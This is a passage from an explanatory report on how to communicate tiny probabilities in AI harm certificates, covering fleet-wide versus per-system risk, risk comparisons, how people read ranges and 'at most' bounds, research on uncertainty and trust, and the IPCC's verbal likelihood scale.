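A developer who reported only the chance of any harm could make the shared fault look like a safety feature, because it lowers that chance from 63 per cent to 0.001 per cent. Yet the average number of systems that cause harm is the same in both cases. If failures are independent, society will probably see a harmful event or two and can learn from them. It will almost certainly see none with a shared fault, but if the fault does appear, 100,000 systems will cause harm in the same year.

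Copies of one AI system run the same software but work in different places and on different tasks, so their risks are probably neither fully independent nor fully shared. Suppose a tenth of each copy's risk comes from a shared fault and the rest is independent. The chance of at least one harmful event is then about 59 per cent, barely lower than before, so a reader could hardly tell from that figure that the shared fault existed. But there is also a one-in-a-million chance over the decade that all 100,000 copies cause harm together.

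A statement of risk "in total" needs the number of systems, the period and an assumption about shared failures. It should also give the chance of many systems failing at once. Without any assumption about how failures are related, the certificate's limit of one in a million per system-year adds up to 100 per cent over a million system-years, so it puts no useful limit on the chance of at least one harmful event. A "per system" figure avoids these assumptions and suits a customer who is buying one copy, but not a regulator who must decide about the whole fleet.

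The 63 per cent is also an upper bound. In the three-model example, the assessor gives a 0.5 per cent weight to the model that predicts 10⁻⁶. If all three models are weighted accordingly and harms are independent under each, the chance of at least one harmful event in ten years is about 0.8 per cent. A newspaper that reported a "63 per cent chance of AI disaster" would overstate the assessor's view by a factor of nearly 80, even though its multiplication was correct.

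### Lightning, driving and micromorts

Perhaps the simplest way to explain a tiny probability is to compare it with a familiar one. The decision analyst Ronald Howard proposed the micromort, a one-in-a-million chance of death, as a unit for this purpose. Driving about 250 miles carries a risk of one micromort, by a common British estimate.

The micromort fits the example certificate badly because it measures one person's chance of dying, whereas the certificate limits the chance that one system causes a harmful event. Suppose a system serves 1,000 equally exposed people. Each person faces at most a thousandth of a micromort per year if class S means the death of one of them, but up to one micromort per year if it means the death of all 1,000 at once. Someone who sees only the figure of one micromort can't tell this second risk from an ordinary risk of dying alone.

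A risk ladder arranges probabilities on a vertical scale, often alongside familiar hazards. For very small risks, the scale usually has to be logarithmic, with each step representing a tenfold change. One in a million would sit a thousandth of a millimetre above the bottom of a one-metre linear scale from 0 to 100 per cent, but a third of the way up a logarithmic scale from one in a billion to 100 per cent.

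That may explain why a probability seems larger and more worrying on a logarithmic line with comparison risks than as a 1-in-X figure, a finding that Ancker and colleagues rate as strong. The studies can't separate the effect of the line from the effect of the comparisons. Comparisons alone may have little effect, since moderate evidence suggests that mentioning the chance of, say, a car accident does not change how large a disease risk seems.

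A comparison can be useful even if it doesn't change the average rating, as long as it helps readers tell a large risk from a small one. The evidence on whether comparisons do this is conflicting. In one study, comparison risks helped people with low numeracy (skill with numbers) distinguish between probabilities. In another, a logarithmic line with the population's risk marked on it helped only people with high numeracy. In a third, risk ladders didn't help, though a large icon array did. The chemical-plant experiments suggest that readers need detailed comparisons that connect with their own experience, which a passing mention of lightning probably doesn't provide. People in one study also preferred a plain number or phrase to "as likely as being struck by lightning".

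Comparisons also raise a moral objection. People choose to drive and benefit from it, but the neighbours of a chemical plant have its risks imposed on them. The engineer Chauncey Starr estimated in 1969 that people accept voluntary risks about a thousand times greater than involuntary ones that bring similar benefits. Later researchers disputed the figure, but the distinction has lasted. A company that says its AI system is safer than driving may appear to be telling people what they ought to accept. The Reactor Safety Study's comparison of nuclear accidents with meteorites drew similar complaints.

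Comparing an AI risk with lightning is also open to a statistical objection, because the lightning figure comes from counting deaths and the figure in an AI certificate comes from models. Lightning kills about 20 people a year in the United States, out of more than 330 million. Suppose class S means the death of one particular user, so that the two risks are at least of the same kind. The certificate's upper bound of 10⁻⁶ is then about 16 times the risk from lightning, while the assessor's best estimate of 10⁻⁸ is about a sixth of it. A writer could use the same evidence to call the AI more or less dangerous than lightning, depending on which figure they chose.

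Defenders of comparisons reply that a comparison can show how large a risk is without implying that anyone should accept it. They also have some evidence that comparisons offend the public less than experts assume. In 1988, Vincent Covello, Peter Sandman and Paul Slovic wrote a manual for chemical-plant managers that ranked types of comparison by how acceptable they expected the public to find them, with comparisons to unrelated risks such as driving near the bottom. When Emilie Roth and colleagues asked laypeople to rate examples from the manual in 1990, the ratings did not match its ranking. But study participants have less reason for anger than people who live beside a real plant, so the result doesn't show that the manual's warnings were needless.

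The statistical objection is easier to answer. A risk ladder can show the range from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁶ as a bar labelled "from models" and the risk from lightning as a point labelled "from records". Better still, the certificate can compare the system with realistic alternatives, such as people doing the same job, an older version of the system or the legal limit. These comparisons are relevant to the decision and work best when every figure uses the same harm, period and unit of exposure.

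## How do people read a range or an "at most" figure?

The example certificate gives a range, from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁶, but its headline version gives only the top figure. The range is more informative, but readers have to decide which part of it to believe, and some will wonder why the experts don't have an answer. The headline is simpler, but it works only if readers notice and remember the words "at most".

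### A cancer risk that could be as low as zero

The closest precedent comes from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), whose deputy administrator told staff in 1992 to describe the uncertainties in their risk assessments, expecting this to raise public confidence. Hardly anyone had tested that assumption, so the EPA paid for experiments. Johnson and Slovic (1994, *Explaining Uncertainty in Health Risk Assessment*) gave volunteers in Oregon one imitation newspaper story each and let them look at it while they answered questions.

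For Study 1, Johnson and Slovic recruited 272 people through a university newspaper to read stories about a hazard. Half of the stories were about an imaginary chemical from an abandoned waste site, and half were about a natural radioactive gas in homes. The EPA put the added risk of cancer at 1 in 1,000 in some stories and 1 in 1,000,000 in others. A quarter of the participants read only that figure. The rest also read that the true risk could be as low as 10 per cent of the figure, 0.1 per cent of it, or zero, which echoes the EPA's wording for upper bounds.

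Since 0.1 per cent of one in a million is one in a billion, 34 of these people effectively read the same range as in the example certificate. None of the ranges detectably changed how people saw the risk or the agency. But many participants had not noticed how the story stated the risk. Sixteen per cent said it did not state the risk. Among the others, 58.5 per cent of those who had read a single number thought they had read a range, and 17 to 29 per cent of those who had read a range thought they had read a single number.

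Study 2 had 180 participants and used only the chemical. Half of the stories now had a whole paragraph on the uncertainty, which put the true risk anywhere from zero to ten times the estimate, and some also had a simple graphic. About a fifth of readers still overlooked the risk figure. Of the remaining readers who were given a single number, 48 per cent reported a range. Johnson and Slovic therefore separately analysed the 92 people who answered both checking questions correctly.

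| Judgement | Read a single number (36 people) | Read a range (56 people) |
|---|---|---|
| The story described a "moderate" or "very great" range of risk | 42% | 86% |
| The risk information is uncertain | 28% | 54% |
| The risk is high | 14% | 34% |
| "Somewhat" or "very" worried | 58% | 73% |

The range readers had some reason to worry more, because a risk of up to 1 in 100 is worse than a risk of 1 in 1,000. The result is also fragile. It leaves out almost half of the sample, including more readers of the single-number story than of the range story, so the two remaining groups may have differed in how carefully they read as well as in which story they read. Only five people made up the 14 per cent who thought the single-number risk was high.

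Of the 56 people who recognised the range, 66 per cent thought discussing it made the EPA seem more honest, and 34 per cent thought it made the EPA seem less competent. Two focus groups, totalling 13 people, reacted in much the same way. One member coined the phrase "honest imbeciles". Many members stressed the upper end of the range, and one ignored the zero, reasoning that the agency would not have announced a risk that didn't exist.

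Two other results from Study 2, both from the full sample, are reasons for caution with very small numbers and graphics. People who read "one in a million" rated the information as more preliminary than people who read "one in a thousand". The graphic made a story seem less trustworthy, whether it showed a single number or a range.

In Study 4, with 217 people, the range had no significant effect on worry or on ratings of the agency's honesty and competence. Johnson and Slovic had made changes that should have produced stronger effects: they moved the waste site to the participants' own city, added the expected number of cancer cases, and explained that the range came from applying animal results to people and that such uncertainty is normal in science. Among the 135 people who passed both checks, the range raised only the perceived risk. Participants' general views, such as whether they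 trusted the government or thought local pollution was serious, predicted their answers much better than the range did.

People who agreed that good science normally produces a range were less worried by the range and less inclined to think the agency incompetent. This is a correlation, so it doesn't show that teaching people about uncertainty would have the same effect.

In Study 4, more than half of the readers given a single number again thought they had read a range. Each story also mentioned that an American's risk of cancer from all causes is about one in four, and Johnson and Slovic suspect that inattentive readers may have taken "one in a million" and "one in four" for the two ends of a range. A certificate that puts its bound next to the risk of driving could cause the same confusion, so a drafter should keep the two figures visibly apart.

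### Believing the worst figure

*Public Response to Uncertainty in Environmental Risk Estimates* (Johnson and Slovic, 2003) summarises this work and later studies. About half of the participants in one Oregon study said they would believe the highest number in a range was the correct one. Another review, *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, notes that the other half disagreed. When participants had to estimate the risk themselves, only 14 per cent put it at or above the top of the official range.

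People who favour the top of the range may be judging the source as much as the number. Half of the Oregon participants agreed that the government announces an environmental problem only when the risk is high. Participants were also doubtful when a range started at zero. The example certificate does better here because its range starts at one in a billion.

Disagreement between experts had a similar effect. The Oregon participants considered a hazard that most scientists rated as a low risk and a few rated as higher, though still low in absolute terms. Most participants assumed the worst and doubted that the majority was right. The three-model example has the same structure, since only model C gives a probability as high as 10⁻⁶, and the assessor thinks model C is very unlikely to be right. Readers who assume the worst would mistake the upper bound of 10⁻⁶ for the risk itself.

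Johnson sent a survey to New Jersey residents who lived within a mile of a factory, and 213 replied. They read that industry experts put the added cancer risk from a plant at 1 in a million, but that the true figure could be as low as 1 in 10 million or as high as 1 in 100,000. Even the highest figure is low by professional standards, yet 87 per cent said they would be "very concerned" about living near the plant. Everyone read the same scenario, so the survey can't show whether the range, the plant or the industry's involvement caused the concern.

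Forty-four per cent of participants thought the experts gave a range because they did not know the risk, and 32 per cent suspected deception, usually to make the risk seem lower. Only 15 per cent mentioned problems with the data or the analysis. An AI developer that certifies its own system is in a similar position to the factory and may face the same suspicion.

### Which values inside a range seem likely?

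A range doesn't show whether values near one end are more probable than the others. *At Home on the Range?* (Dieckmann, Peters and Gregory, 2015) reports three studies of what people assume about this. Readers' assumptions varied a great deal, but depended little on whether the range was for a quantity, such as a temperature, or for a probability.

The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* describes a study in which participants chose between three pictures of a range: all values equally likely, the middle values more likely, or the extremes more likely. The first two were about equally popular, and a small minority chose the third. When the researchers added a best estimate and a level of confidence, fewer people thought that all values were equally likely or that the extremes were more likely.

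It is unclear whether people with better number skills read ranges more accurately. In Dieckmann and colleagues' studies, they were more likely to see values near the middle of a range as the most probable. But *Inferring uncertainty from interval estimates* reports that highly numerate participants, though more accurate overall, were more likely to treat the values as about equally probable.

Both common readings of the example certificate mislead. A reader who treats every value between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁶ as equally likely will be about 90 per cent sure that the probability of harm is above one in ten million, because that share of the range lies above it. The assessor in the three-model example puts the chance of that at only 0.5 per cent.

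Readers who favour the middle of a range need to know which scale to use, because the midpoint depends on it. On an ordinary scale the midpoint is about 5 in 10 million, which is 50 times the assessor's best estimate of 10⁻⁸. On a logarithmic scale, where each step is a factor of ten, it is about 3 in 100 million, or three times the best estimate. The choice of scale makes little difference to a temperature forecast of 10 to 15 degrees, but here it changes the midpoint about sixteenfold.

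Adding a best estimate to the range would help, but an assessor who has no weights for the models has no best estimate. In that case, no view of how likelihood is spread across the range is correct, and a reader who assumes one is adding information that the assessor doesn't have.

People may also assume whichever distribution across the range suits them. Dieckmann, Gregory and colleagues (2017), in *Seeing What You Want to See*, found in two studies that people's motives affect which values in an ambiguous range they consider likely. According to the food authority's guidance, worldviews had this effect even among people with equal number skills and reasoning ability. A graph of the correct distribution reduced the effect, and in one case apparently removed it.

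A wider range leaves more room for this kind of reading. A supporter of an AI company could quote "one in a billion" from the example certificate, while an opponent could quote "one in a million", a figure a thousand times higher, from the same sentence. A graph could settle the argument if the assessor had a distribution to draw, but a plain bar from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁶ would let both people keep quoting the figures they prefer.

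### "Over" and "under"

Taken literally, "at most one in a million" allows any probability from zero to one in a million, but people rarely read such statements that way. Teigen (2022), in *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, explains this with the philosopher Paul Grice's rule of conversation that speakers should give as much information as they can. If a scientist predicts warming of "at least 1.5 degrees", listeners expect something close to that, perhaps 1.7 degrees, because a scientist who expected 4 degrees would have chosen a higher minimum.

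In 2018, Sigrid Hohle and Karl Halvor Teigen used climate forecasts to test how people interpret single bounds on probabilities. On average, participants took "over 50%" to mean 52.4 per cent, "under 50%" to mean 48.1 per cent, and "under 70%" to mean 57 per cent, according to Pearson's *Investigating single bound probability estimates, motivated reasoning, and motivated memory* (2018). Even for "under 70%", which allows any value from 0 to 70, the average answer was in the top fifth of the range.

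The bounds also changed what people thought about. Hohle and Teigen told some participants that a glacier had an "over 30%" chance of shrinking to half its size and others that the chance was "under 50%". When asked for reasons, the "over 30%" group mostly explained why the glacier would melt, while the "under 50%" group mostly explained why the melting might slow down. Participants thought that an expert who said "over 50%" expected the event to happen and that one who said "under 70%" did not. Psychologists call this difference directionality, and phrases such as "a small chance" and "unlikely" differ in the same way.

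If "less than one in a million" works like "under 50%", readers will focus on the reasons why the AI system won't cause harm. They may also infer that the risk is falling, since Hohle and Teigen found that people infer trends from single bounds. But readers will also assume that the true figure is close to the bound. If they place it at 80 to 96 per cent of the bound, as participants did with "under 70%" and "under 50%", their figure will be 80 to 96 times the best estimate in the three-model example. A reader could therefore feel reassured by the wording and still greatly overestimate the probability.

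That prediction goes far beyond the evidence. Hohle and Teigen tested 30, 50 and 70 per cent, where a speaker can naturally choose either "over" or "under". Teigen shows that news stories commonly use "more than" with percentages of every size, but use "less than" mostly with low ones. "Less than one in a million" is therefore an ordinary expression and may reveal less about the speaker's attitude than "less than 70%" does. Teigen also notes that an upper bound sounds less dismissive when it answers a question somebody else has raised. A certificate that puts its bound next to a legal limit would provide that context, unlike a headline.

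"At most" includes the stated number and "less than" excludes it, but this makes no practical difference for a bound of one in a million. Teigen reports that people give narrower ranges with "at least" and "at most" when a quantity is fixed but unknown, such as the distance between two cities, than when it varies, such as the price of a flight. Nobody knows whether people trust one wording more than the other.

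### Forgetting "at most"

If people forget the wording, it cannot have a lasting effect on what they believe the number to be. Pearson gave 101 Americans two climate forecasts with phrases such as "more than 60%" and "less than 60%". After about four minutes of questionnaires, they tried to complete each forecast from memory. Between 40 and 63 per cent recalled the number correctly, depending on the forecast and wording. Only four people recalled "more than" or "less than" in one forecast, and seven in the other.

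Some participants may have remembered the words but thought they only had to fill in a number. So in a second study, with 92 people, Pearson also asked participants to pick the original phrase from a list. Of the 48 who had read "more than 70%" in a forecast about polar bears, 12 chose an answer with "more than" and 30 chose one with "about". People who had read "less than 70%" did better, with 28 of 44 choosing "less than". In the other forecast, which used 40%, fewer than 40% of the readers of either wording recognised it.

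The lost words still seem to have affected people's judgements. On average, participants rated a "more than" forecast as more credible after the delay, although the difference was tiny for the second study's polar bear forecast. The credibility score measured more than trust, because it also included how severe the situation seemed.

These were small online studies for a master's thesis, and they used mid-range probabilities. But they suggest that a newspaper reader could correctly understand "at most one in a million" and, a few minutes later, remember it as "about one in a million". Participants remembered numbers far better than the words attached to them, so a drafter who has a best estimate could guard against this error by stating that estimate as a separate number.

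### Known and unknown odds

A reader may fully understand a range and still dislike it because of ambiguity aversion, a preference for known probabilities over unknown ones. Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 example uses the urn from the first section, which holds thirty red marbles and sixty that are blue or yellow in unknown proportion.

Suppose someone can win $100 by betting on the colour of a marble drawn at random. They know that a third of the marbles are red and the rest are blue or yellow, but not how many are blue. Most people would rather bet on red than on blue. If the choice is instead between "blue or yellow" and "red or yellow", most people prefer "blue or yellow", which they know has a probability of two thirds.

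No single probability for blue can justify both choices. Someone who bets on red because blue seems less likely should also think "red or yellow" is more likely than "blue or yellow", since yellow appears in both. People seem to be avoiding bets that depend on the unknown proportion.

An official could face the same choice between two AI systems. One has a long record showing a yearly probability of harm of about 5 in 10 million. The other has the example certificate, which gives a range from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁶. The midpoint of that range is also about 5 in 10 million, so an ambiguity-averse official would choose the system with the record. But if the assessor's weights in the three-model example are roughly right, the certified system is about 50 times safer.

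The official may not have made a mistake. The infra-Bayesian agents from the first section judge each option by its worst expected result, and they would also choose the system with the record. An official who doubts the assessor's weights has a reason to do the same. In the insurance experiment by Schade and colleagues, more people were willing to pay something for protection when the probability was ambiguous, which suggests that the public would be cautious too.

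People may dislike disagreement even more than vagueness. *Conflictive Uncertainty* reports an experiment about a medicine whose effectiveness was uncertain. Participants gave the sources an average credibility score of 49 when the information was ambiguous and 38 when it was conflicting, a difference of half a standard deviation. The gap was about the same when the sources were doctors. A certificate that attributes its range to disagreement between models A, B and C might therefore lose more credibility than one that gives only the range. But a regulator deciding whether to approve the system would want to know that the models disagree.

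### Does admitting uncertainty reduce trust?

*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports the largest early test of this question. It used official statistics in four online experiments with 4,249 people in total and a field experiment on the BBC News website with 1,531. In the first experiment, some participants read that 1,484,000 people in Britain were unemployed. Others also saw a numerical range ("minimum 1,413,000 to maximum 1,555,000"), and a third group read that there was some uncertainty and that the number could be somewhat higher or lower.

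The researchers then combined the results of the four online experiments. The effects below are in standard deviations and compare each group with people whose text mentioned no uncertainty.

| Outcome | Estimate with a numerical range | Uncertainty in words |
|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the number seems | +0.43 | +0.88 |
| Trust in the number | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in the source | −0.03 | −0.21 |

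An effect of −0.55 means that about 71 per cent of the people who read no warning trusted the number more than the typical person who read the verbal warning did. For the numerical range, the equivalent figure is 56 per cent, close to the 50 per cent that would mean no difference. Readers of a BBC website article that gave the unemployment rate as 3.9 per cent ("between 3.7% and 4.1%") noticed the uncertainty but trusted the figure and the statisticians as much as before.

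When people say that their number is uncertain, it is reasonable for readers to trust the number somewhat less. It would be more worrying if readers trusted the people less for being candid, but van der Bles and colleagues found almost no such loss when the uncertainty was given as a numerical range. They also found no gain in trust, contrary to what the EPA had hoped.

The ranges that reduced trust so little came with a central estimate. In the third experiment, one group read only that unemployment had fallen "by between 17,000 and 215,000", and their trust in the number was roughly a third of a standard deviation lower than among people who read a single figure. The example certificate also gives a range without a central estimate. An assessor who has weights could add a central estimate of 10⁻⁸, but one who refuses to choose weights can't use the format that worked best.

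Adding small qualifying words such as "estimated" to a number did not change readers' trust, but only because they did not notice any uncertainty. Readers might overlook "at most" just as easily.

Later studies broadly agree. The Royal Society's *Numbers speak louder than words when communicating uncertainty in statistics* reports an experiment on COVID-19 statistics with more than 10,000 people in 12 countries. A numerical range slightly reduced trust in the statistics but not in their source, while a vague statement that the number could be higher or lower reduced both. *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* (Dries, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) combined 28 studies and found that communicating uncertainty had no overall effect on trust in the source. Individually, 23 of the studies found no effect.

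*A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* (Guo, Liu and Chen, 2025) covers 43 articles. Technical uncertainty, which includes numerical ranges, left credibility unchanged but made attitudes slightly less favourable, by 0.15 standard deviations. Disagreement between experts also left credibility unchanged and made attitudes less favourable by 0.12. Admitting gaps in knowledge slightly raised credibility, by 0.09. Effects this small would be hard to notice in any one case.

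An average effect close to zero can hide opposite reactions. Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025) proposed in *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency* that uncertainty reduces trust most among people whose beliefs the evidence supports. If so, a wide range would disappoint readers who already think AI systems are safe and want the certificate to confirm it. Van der Bles and colleagues had found no such pattern for immigration statistics. People who disliked immigration trusted the numbers less, but they reacted to the uncertainty in much the same way as everyone else.

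Reactions may also differ between countries. *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty for Adults’ Understanding* reports online trials in Norway and the United States that compared ways of presenting the results of a study on wearing glasses to protect against COVID-19. In Norway, adding a margin of error to a plain-language summary made the information seem less trustworthy. In the American trial, the effect was much smaller and not statistically significant.

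Most of this research covers uncertainty about a number, whereas "given model set M" raises doubt about the method that produced it. *Effects of communicating scientific uncertainty on trust and decision making* calls the second kind indirect uncertainty and says that researchers know little about its effects. In one earlier experiment on eye protection, readers found an infographic less trustworthy when it indicated that the evidence was low quality. A clear statement that the bound fails if every model is wrong could well reduce trust more than the range itself does, which may be appropriate if the models deserve little trust.

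### Ranges that span several powers of ten

The ranges in the trust experiments were narrow compared with those in a harm certificate. The example certificate's range covers a factor of a thousand. The widest range van der Bles and colleagues used, 17,000 to 215,000, covers a factor of about 13, and the BBC's covered a few tenths of a percentage point. The New Jersey survey used a range covering a factor of a hundred but had no comparison group.

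Study 1 by Johnson and Slovic included a thousandfold range ending at one in a million, but it is a weak test. Only 34 people read the range, and they saw its lower end as "0.1%" of the estimate, so they had to calculate the figure themselves. The range had no detectable effect, perhaps because readers don't care about the lower end, or perhaps because they didn't calculate it.

Another question in the Oregon research used the same two probabilities. Participants imagined that the government had tried to get a more accurate number and revised an estimate from one in a million to one in a billion. A third did not feel safer, and half were unsure whether the second estimate had been made more competently. Most agreed that the two studies together described the risk better than either alone.

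Sources disagree somewhat about whether the width of a range matters. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion*, an overview of the research, advises that people may receive a narrow range better than a wide one. Yet when van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled a range, people saw no more or less uncertainty in the number. Compared with the original range, only the narrowest one increased trust, and only slightly. The researchers suspect that participants couldn't tell whether a range was wide or narrow for its subject. Readers of the example certificate could have the same difficulty, because many may see "between one in a billion and one in a million" as two versions of the same very small number.

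## Do verbal likelihood scales such as the IPCC's work for very rare events?

If many readers can't tell one in a million from one in a billion, a drafter might replace both with a phrase such as "extremely unlikely". The best-known attempt to give such phrases a fixed meaning comes from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research for 195 governments. The IPCC uses a likelihood scale, a fixed list of phrases with a numerical range for each, and rates the quality of the evidence separately. The phrases are almost useless for a harm certificate, because the lowest one covers everything from zero to 1 per cent. The separate rating is more useful, because the certificate's numbers don't show how good the evidence behind them is.

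### Seven phrases and a rating of the evidence

Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, define the scale like this:

| Phrase | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
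| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The IPCC scale's ranges overlap on purpose. An event with a probability of one in a million is "exceptionally unlikely", but an author could also truthfully call it "unlikely". The psychologist David Budescu, who led several of the main experiments on the scale, and his colleagues suspected that most people would find this confusing, though they had no data on it. Mastrandrea and colleagues prefer a numerical range or a full probability distribution to the phrases when the evidence supports one.

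The IPCC uses "confidence" to mean a rating of the evidence and agreement behind a finding. Authors judge the evidence to be limited, medium or robust, and the agreement to be low, medium or high. They then choose one of five confidence levels, from "very low" to "very high". No formula connects these steps, and two teams could rate the same evidence differently. Confidence is also not a probability. In the previous assessment, it had its own numerical scale, which the IPCC's working groups sometimes interpreted differently.

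How authors combine confidence and likelihood ratings depends on how much they know. If they know only the direction of a change or its order of magnitude, they give a confidence level where they can, but no likelihood. If they can give a range, they state how likely the true value is to fall inside it or, failing that, how confident they are in the range. If they can work out the probability of an event, they may use a likelihood phrase, but their confidence should then be "high" or "very high", and they needn't state it. Readers who know this rule can therefore take a likelihood phrase with no stated confidence to imply good evidence.

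The example certificate gives a range but no probability that the range is right. Under the IPCC's rules, its writers would have to rate their confidence in the range, explain what determines its two ends and estimate how wrong the structure of the models could be. They could write "exceptionally unlikely" only if they had high confidence in the probability itself, and therefore in the model set M.

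The guidance also recommends rating a finding separately from any other finding it depends on. This suits a model-conditional bound well. A mathematical proof might justify very high confidence that the probability of harm is at most 10⁻⁶ if one of the models is adequate. The proof is no evidence that any of them is adequate, and confidence in that claim could be rated "medium" or "low" in the certificate without changing the 10⁻⁶ bound.

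The IPCC is now working on its Seventh Assessment, and the 2010 guidance still seems to be in force. The IPCC's *Background material* (2026), which workshop organisers wrote and the panel has not endorsed, cites that guidance as the basis for confidence ratings. The *Background material* also reserves both ratings for human judgement, so a certifier who followed it could not have the verifier compute its own confidence.

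Janzwood (2020), in *Confident, likely, or both?*, reports complaints that authors applied the IPCC's framework inconsistently in the Fifth Assessment and that the differences between its scales remain unclear. Miersch, Lamb and colleagues (2026), including Mastrandrea, add in *Operationalising the IPCC uncertainty guidance for climate policy evaluation* that confidence statements often rest on expert judgement rather than a repeatable process. They propose using systematic reviews to make ratings easier to trace, at least for research on the effects of past policies. A certifier who borrowed the confidence scale would need a similar way to make ratings traceable, or "high confidence" might mean only that the certifier felt sure.

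### Everything below 1 per cent

On the IPCC scale, "exceptionally unlikely" covers both the certificate's upper bound of 10⁻⁶ and a probability of 0.9 per cent, which is 9,000 times as high. In a fleet of 100,000 systems, a yearly probability of 0.9 per cent per system means about 900 harmful systems a year, while 10⁻⁶ means one every ten years on average. If the legal limit is one in 100,000, an official can't tell from the phrase whether the system meets it.

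The phrase also depends on the unit of exposure. If harms were independent, the chance of at least one harmful event across the fleet over ten years could be as high as 63 per cent under the certificate's upper bound, which is "about as likely as not" on the IPCC scale. With the assessor's weights for the three models, the chance was 0.8 per cent, or "exceptionally unlikely". A developer and a critic could therefore use different official IPCC phrases for the same fleet and appear to contradict each other.

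The critic would be misusing "about as likely as not", because 63 per cent is only an upper bound, and Mastrandrea and colleagues warn against using the phrase to express a lack of knowledge. But the scale has no phrase for the fleet's actual range of 0.1 to 63 per cent.

Adding phrases to the bottom of the scale is difficult because people can greatly overestimate the probabilities those phrases are meant to convey. European drug regulators have a verbal scale that goes lower, with "rare" for side effects in between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 patients and "very rare" for those in fewer than 1 in 10,000. When Dianne Berry, Peter Knapp and Theo Raynor asked members of the public in 2002 what these terms meant, the average answer for "very rare" was about 4 per cent, or 400 times the top of the official range. A certificate would also need several more phrases below "very rare" to separate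 10⁻⁵ from 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁹, and ordinary English doesn't have them.

### Readings pulled towards the middle

Budescu, Stephen Broomell and Han-Hui Por reported the first large test of the IPCC's phrases in 2009. They showed 223 people sentences from the panel's 2007 report and asked what probability each sentence conveyed. The answers differed a good deal from the IPCC's definitions, even among people who could look at the definitions while they answered. Participants who saw a numerical range beside each phrase gave answers closer to the definitions.

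A national survey in the United States gave similar results. Readers' interpretations varied with their politics and their beliefs about climate change, but printing numbers beside the words helped whatever their views. In 2014 Budescu and his colleagues published a much larger study, with 25 samples in 24 countries and 17 languages. Across the samples, people took the phrases to mean probabilities closer to 50 per cent than the IPCC intended, so their estimates were too low for "very likely" and too high for "very unlikely". When the numbers were printed beside the phrases, readers came closer to the official meanings, distinguished the phrases better and agreed more across languages.

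Any confusion about the phrases would produce part of the pull towards 50 per cent. A person who misunderstands "very unlikely" can't guess far below 5 per cent but can guess far above it, so mistakes raise the average. The problem for a certificate is no smaller for having this explanation. The 24-country study tested nothing lower than "very unlikely", but a reader who took "exceptionally unlikely" to mean 2 per cent would be only just outside the official range, yet their estimate would be 20,000 times the certificate's upper bound.

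The placement of the numbers also matters. In 2019, Bonnie Wintle and colleagues tested 924 participants on the American intelligence agencies' scale of phrases, in which the lowest category is 1 to 5 per cent. Some participants saw the range in brackets straight after the phrase. Others had to click to open a table or hold the mouse over the phrase, and a control group saw no numbers. Participants' readings matched the official meanings 66 per cent of the time with the brackets and 32 per cent of the time in the control group. The table and the mouse-over text gave no substantial improvement.

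These gains may partly reflect copying, since someone who has just read "very unlikely (5–20%)" can answer correctly without understanding the risk any better. Still, the result is a good reason to put the meaning of a phrase in brackets beside it rather than in an appendix. The brackets should also contain the certificate's own figures, because "exceptionally unlikely (0–1%)" would follow the IPCC scale exactly but invite readers to imagine a risk of up to 1 in 100.

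### "Unlikely" and "a small probability"

Phrases for the same low probability can differ in directionality, as "over 50%" and "under 50%" did. "A small probability" draws attention to the event happening, while a negative phrase such as "unlikely" draws attention to it not happening. Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues (2025) report eight experiments on directionality, with 4,150 participants, in *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*. They suspected that the IPCC's phrases for low probabilities, which are nearly all negative, make scientists seem to disagree.

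In the first experiment, 301 participants from the United Kingdom did four short tasks. They translated a phrase into a percentage and chose a reason to complete a sentence such as "It is unlikely that the area will be flooded, because…". They also imagined a scientist using the phrase about a temperature rise of 3°C in a televised discussion, and judged whether that scientist agreed with the others. Finally, they chose an amount that fitted the phrase from a graph of projected sea-level rise.

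| Phrase | Average probability | Chose a reason against the flood | Thought the scientist disagreed with the others | Chose a sea-level rise outside the projections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Unlikely" | 19% | 91% | 53% | 61% |
| "The likelihood is low" | 18% | 86% | 35% | 40% |
| "A small probability" | 15% | 43% | 26% | 21% |
| "A small possibility" | 15% | 21% | 22% | 23% |

The four phrases conveyed much the same probability, but most people who read "unlikely" thought of reasons why the flood wouldn't happen. Most also matched the word to a sea-level rise that the projections didn't include. A second experiment, with 481 people, used a simpler graph showing how many of 200 models predicted each rise. Sixty per cent of the "unlikely" group chose a rise that no model predicted, compared with 11 per cent of the "small possibility" group. People who answered all three questions about the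 graph correctly made the same choice just as often, so misreading the graph doesn't explain the result.

Juanchich and colleagues then replaced the imagined debate with newspaper headlines and asked 414 people how many out of 100 climate scientists would agree with each forecast. For a forecast of warming in Australia, the typical reader of "a small possibility" gave a higher number than about 88 per cent of those who read "unlikely". For a forecast of less rain in Africa, the figure was only about 58 per cent. Readers also thought the Australian forecast had less scientific evidence behind it when it used "unlikely", but there was no clear difference for the African forecast.

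The fifth experiment is the most useful for a certificate because it included a number. In it, 802 people each received one of four versions of an IPCC forecast about warming of 3°C.

| The IPCC's forecast | Scientists who would agree, out of 100 | Readers who thought it drew attention to 3°C being reached |
|---|---|---|
| "Unlikely" to reach 3°C | 42 | 34% |
| "A small probability" of reaching 3°C | 59 | 75% |
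| "A 10–33% probability" of reaching 3°C | 62 | 79% |
| "Likely" not to reach 3°C | 40 | 39% |

The numerical range had about the same effect as "a small probability". Calling the opposite outcome "likely" did not raise perceived agreement when the sentence contained a "not". Positive wording did raise it in another experiment, where the forecast was that warming would "likely" be less than 2°C. Concern about climate change was almost the same in all four groups, so the phrases that drew attention to the event did not cause more alarm.

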